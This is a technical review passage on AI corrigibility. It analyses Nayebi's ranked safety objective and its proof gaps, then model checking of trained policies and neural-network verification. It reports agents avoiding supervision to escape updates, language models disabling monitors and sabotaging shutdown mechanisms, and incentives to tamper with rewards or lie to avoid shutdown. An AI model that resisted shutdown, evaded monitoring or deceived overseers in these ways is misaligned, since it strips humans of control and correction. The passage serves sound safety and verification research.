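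Agents that couldn't refuse the update learned to avoid supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits, compared with 7.82 for ordinary agents. They also picked about a third fewer ripe fruits, so they lost some reward by avoiding the update. An overseer who saw only the supervised fruit would have thought that these agents rarely picked unripe fruit, although they still picked plenty of it elsewhere.

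Hudson also found that when the prompt described the transformed goal instead of the original one, language models were much less likely to disable a monitor that could shut them down.

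## Proving safety for an objective built from ranked terms

Penalties, payments for being off and the corrigibility transformation all concern how an agent responds to being stopped. Nayebi covers several kinds of behaviour at once with an objective that sums five terms, weighted so that the safety terms outrank the task. He proves that every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the off switch alone, sends only true messages and keeps its impact low. He also bounds how often an imperfectly trained agent does otherwise. The result about waiting needs only a small repair, but the results about truth and impact need stronger assumptions, and the extension to many rounds applies only to agents that give almost no weight to the future.

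### An impossibility result for a single reward

Nayebi starts with agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. He considers partially observed decision processes with three features:

- A shutdown action leads to a state that pays 0 forever.
- A tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine reward.
- Some catastrophic states pay a positive reward, although humans consider them bad.

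Nayebi proves that no reward function satisfies all five criteria of Soares and colleagues across all such processes. An agent that can get any reward by continuing will not choose to shut down, and tampering yields more reward than any honest course of action. In the third part of the proof, the agent passes through a catastrophic state to reach a valuable resource. This part doesn't work as written, because the resource yields only half as much reward as tampering, which is still available. However, the incentive to tamper is enough to prove the result.

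Each of the three features removes one of the designer's options: rewarding the agent for being off, offering more reward than tampering would give, or penalising catastrophes. The result therefore doesn't rule out single rewards in general. For example, the delivery robot leaves its wire alone when it maximises a single reward with an added penalty of 2 for cutting the wire, because its model has no tampering action.

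Nayebi's own objective is a weighted sum, which is also a single number. He replies that the gaps between the weights make the safety terms "strictly dominate the bounded task reward". This explains why the task can't outweigh safety, but it doesn't address tampering. With the example weights used below, the sum never exceeds 13, so the tampering action would fix the reward above 26. The 2026 version penalises changing the agent's values, but in the example the penalty is at most 3, so an agent that maximises whatever reward it receives would still tamper.

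The impossibility result does not apply to Nayebi's first theorem because the theorem concerns a different problem, the partially observed off-switch game, where the assistant can only act, wait for approval or switch itself off. A fixed utility function scores what happens, so the assistant gains nothing by changing a reward signal.

The bound on the task reward is also essential. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi objected that an unrestricted task reward can outweigh finite penalties. His own weights are also finite, and they work only because the task utility stays between −B and B.

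### The five terms and their weights

The assistant maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the weights are positive and each is smaller than the one before.

| Term | Value | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 8 |
| U₂, switch access | minus the change in the chance that the off switch works | 6 |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, −1 if any is false | 4 |
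| U₄, low impact | minus the average change in a list of other quantities, from −1 to 0 | 3 |
| U₅, task | the ordinary task utility, from −B to B | 1 |

The second and fourth terms measure change against the do-nothing baseline. The fourth adapts attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The designer chooses these goals. Nayebi's examples include goals based on whether the agent can still be switched off within one step, the power supply is intact and the agent's values are unchanged.

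Both terms compare expected values, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose the assistant thinks the switch has a 0.5 chance of working, and some action would break a working switch but repair a broken one. The chance would still be 0.5 after the action, so neither term penalises the action for its effect on the switch.

The weights must satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

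α₄ > (2B/|c|)α₅

Here c is the smallest possible nonzero impact penalty. If B = 1 and c = −1, so an action has either no impact or the full impact, the conditions for the example weights are 8 > 6.5, 4 > 2.5 and 3 > 2.

The third condition is harder to meet when small impacts are possible. If an action has a 0.1 per cent chance of changing one of two listed quantities from 1 to 0, its penalty is 0.0005, and α₄ must exceed 4,000 times α₅. Nayebi suggests rounding every penalty up to a multiple of some fixed step, and that step then serves as |c|. He also suggests ignoring impacts below a threshold, but this doesn't solve the problem because an impact just above the threshold still has a tiny penalty.

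### The swap argument

Nayebi takes a policy that sometimes does something unsafe, replaces the unsafe choice with a safe one, and shows that the total goes up, so the original policy can't have been optimal. For each swap, Nayebi compares the lowest total the safe choice can produce with the highest total the unsafe choice can produce.

| Unsafe choice | Safe choice | Lowest total if safe | Highest total if unsafe | Margin |
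|---|---|---|---|---|
| act or switch itself off | wait | 8 − 4 − 3 − 1 = 0 | −8 + 4 + 1 = −3 | 3 |
| send a false message | send a true one or none | 8 + 4 − 3 − 1 = 8 | 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 | 3 |
| send a true message that has an impact | send a true one that has none | 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 | 8 + 4 − 3 + 1 = 10 | 1 |

In general, the margins are

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Δ₃ = |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅

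and the three weight conditions make them positive. Once the assistant waits, tells the truth and has no impact, only the task term is left, so it chooses among the remaining messages the one that is best for the task.

The first swap works regardless of what the human knows or how she decides. This is an advantage over the off-switch games in which an assistant waits only because it expects the human to judge well. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion example, an assistant with Nayebi's first term and suitable weights would still wait once the human could see the full version number. If the assistant couldn't tell her the code's type, waiting would lower the average payoff from 4/3 to 7/6.

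#### The missing second weight

The weight α₂ does not appear in any of the margins. The proof assumes that U₂ is zero whenever the assistant waits, on the grounds that waiting never disables the switch. This was automatically true under the faulty 2025 definition of a working switch, but it can be false under the 2026 definition. If the human approves an electrical repair that the assistant knows will cut the power to the switch, the assistant has waited, but U₂ is −1.

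With the example weights, waiting can then give a total as low as 0 − 6 = −6, less than the −3 that the assistant can get by switching itself off. Raising α₁ from 8 to 11 makes the lowest total for waiting −3 and the highest total for the alternatives −6, which restores the margin of 3. This guarantees that the assistant waits, but not that the switch keeps working, since an approved action may still break it. The swaps for false messages and impacts also need larger margins if the human's reply can affect the switch.

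#### Statements about hidden facts

The truthfulness swap fails when the assistant can't tell whether its message is true. When the delivery robot's sensor reads "working", the button does work in 171 of every 172 cases. Suppose the robot gets this reading, and the overseer approves a trip only if the robot reports that its button works. The task utility is 1 for a trip and 0 for a refusal. If the robot stays silent, its total is 8 + 4 + 0 = 12. If it reports that the button works, the truthfulness term averages 170/172, and the total is about 8 + 3.95 + 1 = 12.95. The optimal policy is therefore to make the report, which is false in 1 of every 172 cases. This contradicts the theorem's conclusion that an optimal assistant never sends a false message.

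The proof errs by replacing only the false reports. The robot can't tell which reports are false, so it would have to give up the 171 true ones as well, and would lose more on the task than it gained in truthfulness. With the example weights, the swap is guaranteed to improve the objective only if the message is false with probability above 5/8. The argument for the impact swap has a similar gap, because the same message can lead to an impact after one reply and to none after the other.

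A designer can repair the truthfulness result by restricting the assistant to statements about its own observations. "My sensor reads working" is true in all 172 cases, and the assistant knows it. The human then has to judge how reliable the sensor is.

The impact term can give the assistant a reason to get itself switched off, even when the term works as intended. Suppose a job has an impact of 1 if the human approves it and none if she switches the assistant off. If avoiding that impact is worth 3 and the task is worth at most 2 more than being off, the assistant chooses the true statements most likely to make her switch it off. This violates the third criterion of Soares and colleagues, which forbids any incentive to cause a shutdown.

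### Weighted sums and true rankings

The robot accepts a small risk of a false report because a weighted sum only approximates a ranking. Under a true ranking, also called a lexicographic order, a lower term matters only when the options tie exactly on every higher term. No gain on the task could then justify even one false report in 172, so the robot would stay silent.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the difference between ranked terms and a weighted sum to one axiom of expected utility theory, called continuity. Continuity means that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If C is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than B, no such gamble exists. Without continuity, one number can't represent the preferences, but a list of numbers compared in order can. A weighted sum satisfies continuity,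 so it always allows a small enough risk to safety in exchange for a gain on the task.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* recommends a true ranking for shutdown, in which obeying the instruction matters infinitely more than the task. The assistant should prefer being off if told "shut down" and staying on if told "don't shut down". Nayebi's first term instead rewards the assistant for waiting, regardless of what the human then decides.

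The same paper describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next task would lead to a shutdown. Several models from 2025, including GPT-5, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages. Developers therefore can't assume that a model follows their intended ranking of instructions.

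Under a true ranking, if a network estimates the first term with even slight noise, two options almost never tie, so the noise determines the choice and the lower terms have no effect. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents several algorithms for learning with ranked rewards and proves that they converge to policies that are optimal under the ranking. But convergence describes the long run, and a verifier needs to know how far the policy is from optimal when training stops. Weighted sums make this easier because they have margins.

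### How errors enter the proof

Nayebi's second theorem covers one round with an imperfect objective and an imperfect policy. A failure means that the assistant acts without approval, switches itself off, sends a false message or has an impact. The theorem gives the bound

P(failure) ≤ (planning error + 4 × objective error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

With the example weights and both errors at 0.01, this is 0.05 × (1/3 + 1/3 + 1), or about 0.083. The third margin contributes the most, 0.05, because it is the smallest.

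Suppose one kind of failure, acting without approval, has probability p. Replacing those actions with waiting would raise the assistant's expected total by at least pΔ₁. The policy's expected total is within the planning error of the best policy's, so pΔ₁ can't exceed the planning error. If the objective is exact, p is at most 0.01/3, or about 0.003.

How the objective error affects the bound depends on which objective is used to measure the planning error. Nayebi uses the true objective, so the bound doesn't need to include the objective error. But his proof converts the totals from the true objective to the learned one and back, which adds four times the objective error. Without these conversions, the bound falls from 0.083 to 0.017.

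In practice, a verifier is more likely to know how far the policy falls short on the learned objective. The scores of the two policies being compared can then each be wrong by the objective error, so the verifier has to add twice that error to the planning error. This gives 0.03 × 5/3 = 0.05. The published bound is valid in both cases but looser than necessary. All three versions depend on the swaps, so they cover false messages and impacts only under the stronger assumptions above. In the sensor example, the robot would still send a false report once in 172 times even if both errors were zero.

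The same calculation works for the delivery robot. With an added penalty of 1.5, cutting the wire returns 7.5 and going returns 8, so the margin is 0.5. A policy that is 0.05 short of optimal can cut the wire at most 0.05/0.5 = 10 per cent of the time. Since 20 per cent of trips bring a stop request, the robot could ignore a request on 2 per cent of its trips, twice the limit. An added penalty of 2 doubles the margin and lowers that share to 1 per cent. If the learned objective's value for any policy's return could also be wrong by 0.01, the numerator would become 0.07, and the robot could again exceed the limit.

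The second theorem also guarantees a benefit to the human under Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions. If rounds without a failure average 0.5 in task utility, the published bound of 0.083 implies an overall average of at least 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.083, or about 0.375.

### Many rounds

Nayebi's third theorem extends the result to T rounds with discount factor γ. It also covers sub-agents, but only by assuming that each new one inherits the same objective.

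Replacing an unsafe action with waiting still raises the total for that round by at least the margin. It can also change every later round, and the proof has to allow for all of them getting worse. Let M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, which bounds the absolute value of any round's total. The total for each later round can fall by at most 2M, so the discounted loss is at most 2Mγ/(1 − γ). The theorem requires all three margins to be larger than this.

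For the example weights, M is 22 and the smallest margin is 1, so 44γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/45.

Choosing other weights helps little. By the theorem's definitions, the third margin is |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅, which is less than α₄. The first three weights are each larger than α₄, so M is more than 4α₄. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9. Taking the other two margins into account lowers the limit to 1/11. Multiplying the rewards by a constant doesn't help, because it changes both sides equally. Designers often use discount factors of 0.9 or more. With a discount factor of 1/9, a reward three rounds away counts for less than 0.2 per cent of its value.

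Nayebi's appendix gives a limit of 1/3 on the discount factor γ when c = −1. The derivation raises α₄ while holding the other weights fixed, but the first three weights must stay above α₄, so they have to rise too. For larger discount factors, Nayebi recommends clipping the reward (capping its size), but γ must still be below 1/4. If rewards lie between −M and M, the three margins can add up to at most 2M, so the smallest is at most 2M/3. The condition then requires 2M/3 > 2Mγ/(1 − γ), which gives γ < 1/4.

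The restriction on γ reflects a real incentive to deceive the human, which comes from the reward for deferring to her. The assistant receives a reward of 8 for each round it waits, as long as it is on. If the deference term gives no reward after a shutdown, an assistant with γ = 0.9 and a long horizon loses about 72 in discounted future reward when the human switches it off. A lie reduces its reward by only 8, so it gains by lying whenever the lie lowers the probability of shutdown by more than 1/9.

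The failure bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. It includes the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … with one term per round, because discounting gives late failures little weight in the objective. With the example weights, γ = 0.02 and both errors at 0.01, the bound is 0.55 for one round and about 28 for two, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

One solution is to set γ to 0 and put the estimated long-run value of the task into the fifth term, much as Hudson does in the corrigibility transformation. The second theorem then applies to each round separately, and the chance of any failure in ten rounds is at most ten times the chance in one. The estimate must still lie between −B and B, and errors in it count towards the objective error.

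#### Benefit and loss of control

The third theorem's guarantee of benefit to the human almost never applies. It requires the total error to be no more than a quantity proportional to g − B, where g is the lowest expected task utility of any round without a failure and B is the largest possible task utility. Since g cannot exceed B, the condition can hold only if g equals B and the total error is zero.

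B appears because the proof allows being off to be worth as much as the best task outcome. If the designer instead assumes that being off is worth 0, g replaces g − B and small errors become acceptable, but the restriction on γ remains.

The theorem also gives a bound for the control meter L, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as humans lose control. If no failure occurs, the probability that L exceeds a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For λ close to 1, this bound is about 0.61 for a single round and 0.995 for 100 rounds, so the theorem would still hold if humans lost control in almost every 100-round run.

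The bound is weak because it assumes the meter can move by as much as 1 in each round. If the noise moves it by at most 0.01 per round, the same inequality gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁻²² for 100 rounds. But the proof also requires that the meter is not expected to rise in any round, so every approved action must have a risk rating of zero, which is unlikely for a useful agent.

### Rewarding waiting directly

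One objection is that Nayebi rewards the assistant for waiting and then proves that it waits. The conclusion is unsurprising because the first weight is large enough to outweigh everything else. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is more informative in this respect, since its robot waits out of uncertainty about what the human wants.

The objection is right about the first theorem, but a margin is more useful to a verifier than a surprising result. Rewarding the robot directly for waiting makes its waiting depend on a few weights that anyone can check, whereas explaining waiting by uncertainty makes it depend on the robot's beliefs and on how well the human judges. The margin also shows how much planning error the designer can tolerate, which "safety comes first" does not. Writing out the margins shows which term has the smallest one. In the example it is impact, and raising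 α₄ alone from 3 to 3.5 would increase the third margin from 1 to 1.5 but lower the other two from 3 to 2.5.

With a direct reward, designers also don't need to list every way an agent could resist being stopped, because Nayebi's first term counts every move except waiting as a failure.

Waiting is then hard to define. In the game, waiting is a labeled move and the human always gets to reply. A real agent might send its request over a link it knows is down and go ahead when the request times out. If the software counts this as waiting, the agent gets the full reward. Even with a good definition, the proof shows that the agent asks first, but not that it stops when interrupted.

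### Measuring the terms

In 2025, Nayebi called the framework implementable and suggested a way to measure each term in current language models. The 2026 version drops these suggestions and describes the results as "not a turn-key solution" for such models. The later description is more accurate, because most of the suggested methods measure something other than the corresponding term in the proof.

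For deference, the 2025 text proposes using the probability that the model produces its stop marker. This measures how likely the model is to end its text, not whether it asks before acting. A better measure would come from software outside the agent that every action must pass through and that records whether a human approved the action first. This software could also block unapproved actions, so the designer would depend less on the reward.

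The switch-access term requires two probabilities, the chance that the switch works after the agent's move and the chance that it would have worked if the agent had done nothing. Engineers can estimate the first by pressing the switch in test runs. About 300 presses without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the switch fails less than 1 per cent of the time under those conditions. The second is harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the same moment both with and without the agent's move. Engineers would have to compare many similar runs or rely on a simulator.

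To test truthfulness, Nayebi suggests checking answers against retrieved documents and using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Neither test shows whether a robot's report about its own button is true. Checking that report requires an independent record of the button's condition and a rule for turning the agent's sentences into precise claims, because a sentence with no precise meaning has no truth value in the model.

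Impact is the hardest of the five terms because the designer has to choose the quantities, estimate how each would have changed without the agent, and find the smallest penalty that can occur. In 2025, Nayebi suggested measuring distances between a network's internal representations. These distances vary continuously, so there may be no smallest penalty unless the designer rounds them. He also acknowledged that the truthfulness and impact measures worked only for chats of about 4,000 tokens and that agents working for hours would need richer data.

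The task term can be an ordinary learned reward if the designer caps it at B. The cap has to apply to the number the agent maximises, since a cap that exists only in the proof doesn't limit what the agent can gain.

The verifier also needs the two errors. Nayebi's abstract refers to terms learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorems require a limit on the error in every possible history. Suppose a learned truthfulness term is right in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and scores a lie as 1 instead of −1 in the remaining case. Its average error is small, but with the example weights, the total is off by 8 in that one case. The objective error is therefore 8, not 0.01, and the failure bound is far above 1. Training can make this worse, because a policy that finds the lie the term misses will score higher by repeating it.

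Planning error is difficult to measure because nobody knows the best policy's score. With the example weights, though, no policy can score more than 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, so a policy that averages 12.95 has a planning error of at most 0.05. But if the best possible task utility is 0.5 instead of 1, even a perfect policy averages only 12.5. The verifier would then have to allow for a planning error of 0.5, and the failure bound would be 0.83 even with a perfectly learned objective.

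## Checking the trained policy itself

Without a useful bound on planning error, a proof about the objective does not cover the trained network. The verifier can instead compute what the network does in the decision model. The result covers only that network, but it requires no assumptions about what the network learned or how close it came to the best policy.

With an added penalty of 2 for cutting the wire, the delivery robot's only optimal policy is to go. Suppose training produces a network that cuts the wire on 2 per cent of trips. Each cut lowers its return by 1, so its planning error is 0.02, on a return of about 8. Nobody would notice such a small shortfall during training. The theorem about optimal policies remains true, but it does not rule out these cuts, because the trained policy is not optimal.

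The share of states in which a network picks the right action cannot replace a bound on planning error. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small policy networks and checked each network with Storm, a probabilistic model checker similar to PRISM. In one task, a simulated taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network picked an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of states but met this requirement with probability 0, which can happen when every run reaches one of the few states where the network chooses badly.

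Even a score of 100 per cent would not prove that the taxi finishes its jobs. Gross counts an action as optimal if the taxi could still do as well as possible afterwards, so a taxi that drives in circles and always refuels in time could pick only optimal actions and never finish a job. Conversely, two networks for a simpler version of the task picked an optimal action in only 39 per cent of states and still completed both jobs with certainty, because all their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the outcome.

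A network may also have learned something other than the intended task. Gross took six networks that completed two jobs with certainty and tested them on three jobs. Four completed all three, and the other two never did. The check on two jobs couldn't reveal this difference because it ended with the second job.

### Building the policy's Markov chain

The random process that remains once the policy is fixed is called a Markov chain. The verifier builds only the part of the chain that the policy can reach:

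1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take a state off the list and run the network on it, exactly as the deployed agent would.
3. Add the transitions for the action that the network picks. If it picks at random, add the transitions for every action with a positive probability, and multiply each by the probability of that action.
4. Put any new states on the list, except those where the property is already decided, and return to step 2.
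5. When the list is empty, solve the chain for the probability of reaching a bad state.

In the last step, x(s) is again the probability of reaching a bad state from s, but the equation no longer has a maximum over actions:

x(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) · x(s′),

where P now describes the chain. The checker sets x(s) to 0 wherever no bad state is reachable, and then only has to solve a system of linear equations.

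For the robot that cuts its wire on 2 per cent of trips, the chain is as follows:

| State | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| live | delivered | 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.784 |
| live | off | 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.196 |
| live | cut | 0.02 |
| cut | delivered | 0.8 |
| cut | ignored | 0.2 |

From "cut", the robot reaches "ignored" with probability 0.2. From "live", the probability is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, so the policy meets the limit of 0.01.

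That limit applies to a single delivery. Over 50 deliveries, the chance of at least one ignored request is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18 per cent. Keeping that chance below 1 per cent would require the robot to cut its wire on no more than about one trip in a thousand. These figures assume that somebody repairs the wire after every trip. If a cut wire stays cut, the chance of an ignored request rises to about 60 per cent. To find this, the verifier has to build the chain for all 50 deliveries and carry the wire's condition over from one trip to the next.

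Rounding errors and unavailable actions can both undermine the result. Storm normally computes probabilities with small rounding errors, and Gross set each threshold 0.0001 below the optimum to allow for them. That tolerance is harmless when the limit is 0.01, but for a limit of one in a million the verifier would need exact arithmetic or a much tighter error bound. If the network picks an action that isn't available in the current state, Gross's software substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The certificate therefore covers the network together with this rule, so the deployed agent must follow it too.

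### The size of chain that tools can handle

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) implements this algorithm on top of Storm. In its largest benchmark, an agent has to avoid two moving obstacles on a slippery grid. With a 10 × 10 grid, the full decision model has 1.08 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 gigabytes. The chain for one trained policy had a million states but only 29 million transitions. COOL-MC took 52 minutes to build it and less than 4 minutes to check it. COOL-MC could also handle an 11 × 11 grid, but not a 12 × 12 grid.

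Fixing the policy shrinks the model less when more of the model's behavior is random. In a taxi benchmark, it reduced the number of states from 8,576 to 252, because the taxi then follows only a few routes. In the obstacle benchmark, it removed few states, because the obstacles can reach almost any position whatever the agent does.

The 2022 tool treated a randomised policy as if it always took its most likely action. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) instead followed every action that had a positive probability, and compared the results. In a game where a climber has to dodge falling objects, using only the most likely actions gave a collision probability of 0, but the true probability was 1. On the delivery robot, the same shortcut would miss every cut wire and give 0 instead of 0.004.

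A collision probability of 1 may be less alarming than it sounds, because the property had no time limit and a policy that repeatedly runs even a small risk will almost certainly collide eventually. Limiting the number of steps makes the result more informative. In the obstacle task, the trained policy collided within 100 steps with probability 0.84. Gross and Spieker also computed the highest probability over all policies, which was 1. That calculation took 2 seconds, compared with 22 minutes for the trained policy, but it gave no information about the network.

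Randomised networks usually give every action a nonzero probability, so they can reach every state that any policy can reach. In all four of Gross and Spieker's tests, the policy's chain had as many states as the full model. A designer can avoid such a large chain by making the deployed agent always take its most likely action. The simpler chain, which follows only those actions, then models the agent correctly.

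The algorithm uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any kind of network. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses language models as policies. Its tool describes each state in a prompt and reads an action from the reply. Querying the model takes most of the time. A small reasoning model took more than four hours to cover the 17 states of a simulated frozen lake, or about 15 minutes per state. It exceeded the five-hour limit on a stock-trading task. The largest chain the tool completed had 691 states.

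On the frozen lake, where the agent has to cross a 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole, four of the five language models fell in with a probability of at least 0.96. The fifth never fell in, but it never reached the goal either, because its chain had only 4 states and the shortest route visits 7 squares. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that each prompt always produced the same reply. Their results therefore don't cover the same models with ordinary random sampling.

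*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied the method to a neural network that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. The full model had 156,579 states and 51 million transitions, while the network's chain had 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. The probability that at least one bridge failed was 3.55 per cent, although the best policy avoids failure entirely. Gross describes the result as slightly above the minimum, but it means a failure in about one of every 28 such groups of bridges. Because the deterioration rates are artificial, the figure is better evidence about the training than about real bridges.

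In another test, Gross made the network's date input always indicate the last four years of the plan, whatever the true date, and the failure probability rose to 7.5 per cent. This suggests that the network does less maintenance near the end, when later failures no longer affect its reward. A certificate for 20 years would therefore not show that the policy is safe in the 21st year. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) extends the same kind of analysis to medical treatment.

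| Year | Policy and task | States in the chain | Transitions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | neural network, obstacles on an 11 × 11 grid | 1,771,561 | 52,433,826 | 70 minutes |
| 2024 | randomised neural network, climbing game | 40,960 | 270,336 | 22 minutes |
| 2025 | language model, stock trading | 691 | 1,899 | 11 minutes |
| 2026 | neural network, bridge maintenance | 27,856 | 227,468 | 51 seconds |

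The later studies covered new kinds of policy and new applications, but none built a larger chain than the one from 2022. They all require discrete states and a policy without memory.

### Continuous states

A real delivery robot has a position, a speed and a battery charge, which can take any value within a range. Its states can't be listed one by one, so the verifier groups them into regions. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) introduced a method of this kind called MOSAIC. It covers the possible starting states with boxes, which give a lower and an upper limit for each variable. It then splits each box into pieces on which the network always picks the same action and, for each piece, computes a new box that contains every state that action could lead to. After repeating this for the chosen number of steps, it counts any box that contains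 a failure state as a failure.

To find out where the network picks an action, MOSAIC adds a layer whose output is negative when the network picks that action and positive when it doesn't. It then computes bounds on this output over the whole box. If the upper bound is below 0, the network picks the action everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is above 0, the network doesn't pick the action anywhere in the box. Otherwise, MOSAIC cuts the box in half and repeats the check on each half.

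The boxes form a finite Markov decision process, even though the policy is fixed. The choices in this process represent uncertainty about where in a box the true state lies. The highest failure probability over these choices is an upper bound on the failure probability from every state in the starting box. If this bound is below the limit, the policy is safe in the model from all of the infinitely many states in that box.

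Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two balancing tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, in which each action had a 0.2 chance of happening twice. They could look 7 steps ahead. Analyzing the pendulum took up to 225,000 regions and about 50 minutes.

A randomised policy is harder to check because the probability of an action can vary within a region. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore gives each transition an interval of probabilities. Suppose the delivery robot's network cuts the wire with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the battery charge. The chance of ignoring a request is then at most 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006 for any charge. Storm now supports models with such intervals (Volk, Heck and colleagues, tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, 2026).

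The published proof that this method gives an upper bound contains a small mistake. It assigns every transition the upper end of its interval at once. In the example, the robot goes with a probability between 0.97 and 0.99 and cuts with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, so the upper ends add up to 1.02, which is impossible. The theorem is still true because the proof can instead use the network's actual probabilities, which lie within the intervals and add up to 1.

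### False alarms

An upper bound can exceed the limit even though the policy is safe. This happens when the regions include states that can't occur, or when the output bounds include values the network can't produce.

Suppose the robot cuts its wire when a certain score is positive. Two neurons in its network each output the battery charge x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the score is the first neuron minus the second minus 0.3. The score is therefore always −0.3, and the robot never cuts the wire. A checker that bounds each neuron separately uses only the fact that each output lies between 0 and 1, so it bounds the score between −1.3 and 0.7 and can't rule out a cut. Splitting the range of x in half narrows the bounds to −0.8 and 0.2 on each half, which still isn't enough. Splitting it into four equal pieces narrows them to −0.55 and −0.05 on each piece, which proves that the robot never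 cuts the wire. A better method keeps each neuron's output as an expression in x, so the two outputs cancel and no splitting is needed.

The shape of the regions can also cause false alarms. A bouncing ball moves fast when it is low and slowly when it is high. A rectangle that contains both of these states also contains the state where the ball is low and slow, and so about to stop bouncing. An octagon can exclude that corner because its diagonal sides can limit combinations of height and speed.

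In Bacci and Parker's version of this task, the agent fails if the ball stops bouncing within 20 steps. The analysis proved that the failure probability was 0 when it used octagons, but gave an upper bound of 0.63 when it used rectangles. Most of that excess came from a shortcut. When a new region lay inside an earlier one, the program reused the earlier region, which also contained states that the ball could not reach at that point. Without the shortcut, the bound with rectangles was 0.006, but the computation took 91 minutes instead of 30.

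On a cruise-control task over 7 steps, the bounds for the same network ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending on the regions and settings. Each bound is valid, so the verifier can use the lowest. The true probability may be even lower, so a bound above the limit doesn't prove that the network has a fault. To look for one, the verifier can run the real network from the suspicious region. A run that fails is a counterexample. If no run fails, the next step is to split the region further.

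### Current tools for neural policies

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides verification tools into those that check a single decision and those that follow the agent over many steps. Most of the mature tools check a single decision. They determine whether any input in a given set can produce a forbidden kind of output. A typical question is whether sensor noise could make a robot drive forward when an obstacle is straight ahead.

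Checking single decisions is enough for some properties. The delivery robot can reach "ignored" only by cutting its wire. If the network never picks that action for any input it could receive while the wire is live, the robot never ignores a request, however many trips it makes. Collisions are harder to rule out this way, because a series of individually reasonable moves can lead to a position where no move is safe.

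The tools either search for an input that breaks the rule or compute bounds on all possible outputs. For the bounding method, Marzari and colleagues define a violation as the whole set of possible outputs lying inside the forbidden set. A test based on this definition would pass a network that breaks the rule on half of its inputs. The bounds prove safety only if they do not touch the forbidden set. If they partly overlap it, the checker has to split the inputs and try again.

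Marzari and colleagues compared tools from the international neural-network verification competition on small control tasks and on an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. Many tools performed similarly on the aircraft benchmark. On the control tasks, tools that propagate bounds through the network handled growing numbers of properties better than exact solvers did. Marzari and colleagues singled out α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl as scaling well. Such tools can still need exponentially many splits in the worst case.

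Other tools map the inputs for which a network produces unsafe outputs. On one aircraft task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a tool called PREMAP found 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. A partial map like this is useful for debugging and retraining, but it isn't enough for a safety guarantee, because blocking only the mapped inputs would leave about 9 per cent of the unsafe region open.

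There are no standard benchmarks for checking behaviour over many steps, so nobody can rank those tools in the same way. Transformers, the networks behind language models, are also harder to check because their attention mechanism doesn't fit the piecewise-linear form that many of these tools assume. The Markov chain algorithm avoids this problem by treating the network as a black box, but it has to query the network in every reachable state.

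### A second model for aircraft collision avoidance

The aircraft benchmark comes from the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed. ACAS X warns pilots about nearby aircraft and gives advice such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". Its designers modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, with penalties for near collisions and smaller penalties for disturbing the pilot. They then computed the best advice for each point on a grid of situations and stored it in a large table.

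Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked this advice against a different model. Their model has no probabilities. The aircraft move continuously according to differential equations, and the pilot follows the advice after a limited delay and with at least a minimum acceleration. The team used a theorem prover to establish the positions and speeds at which each piece of advice is safe, then compared the result with the real system's advice. In some situations, according to this model, a pilot could follow the system's advice correctly and still come dangerously close to the other aircraft.

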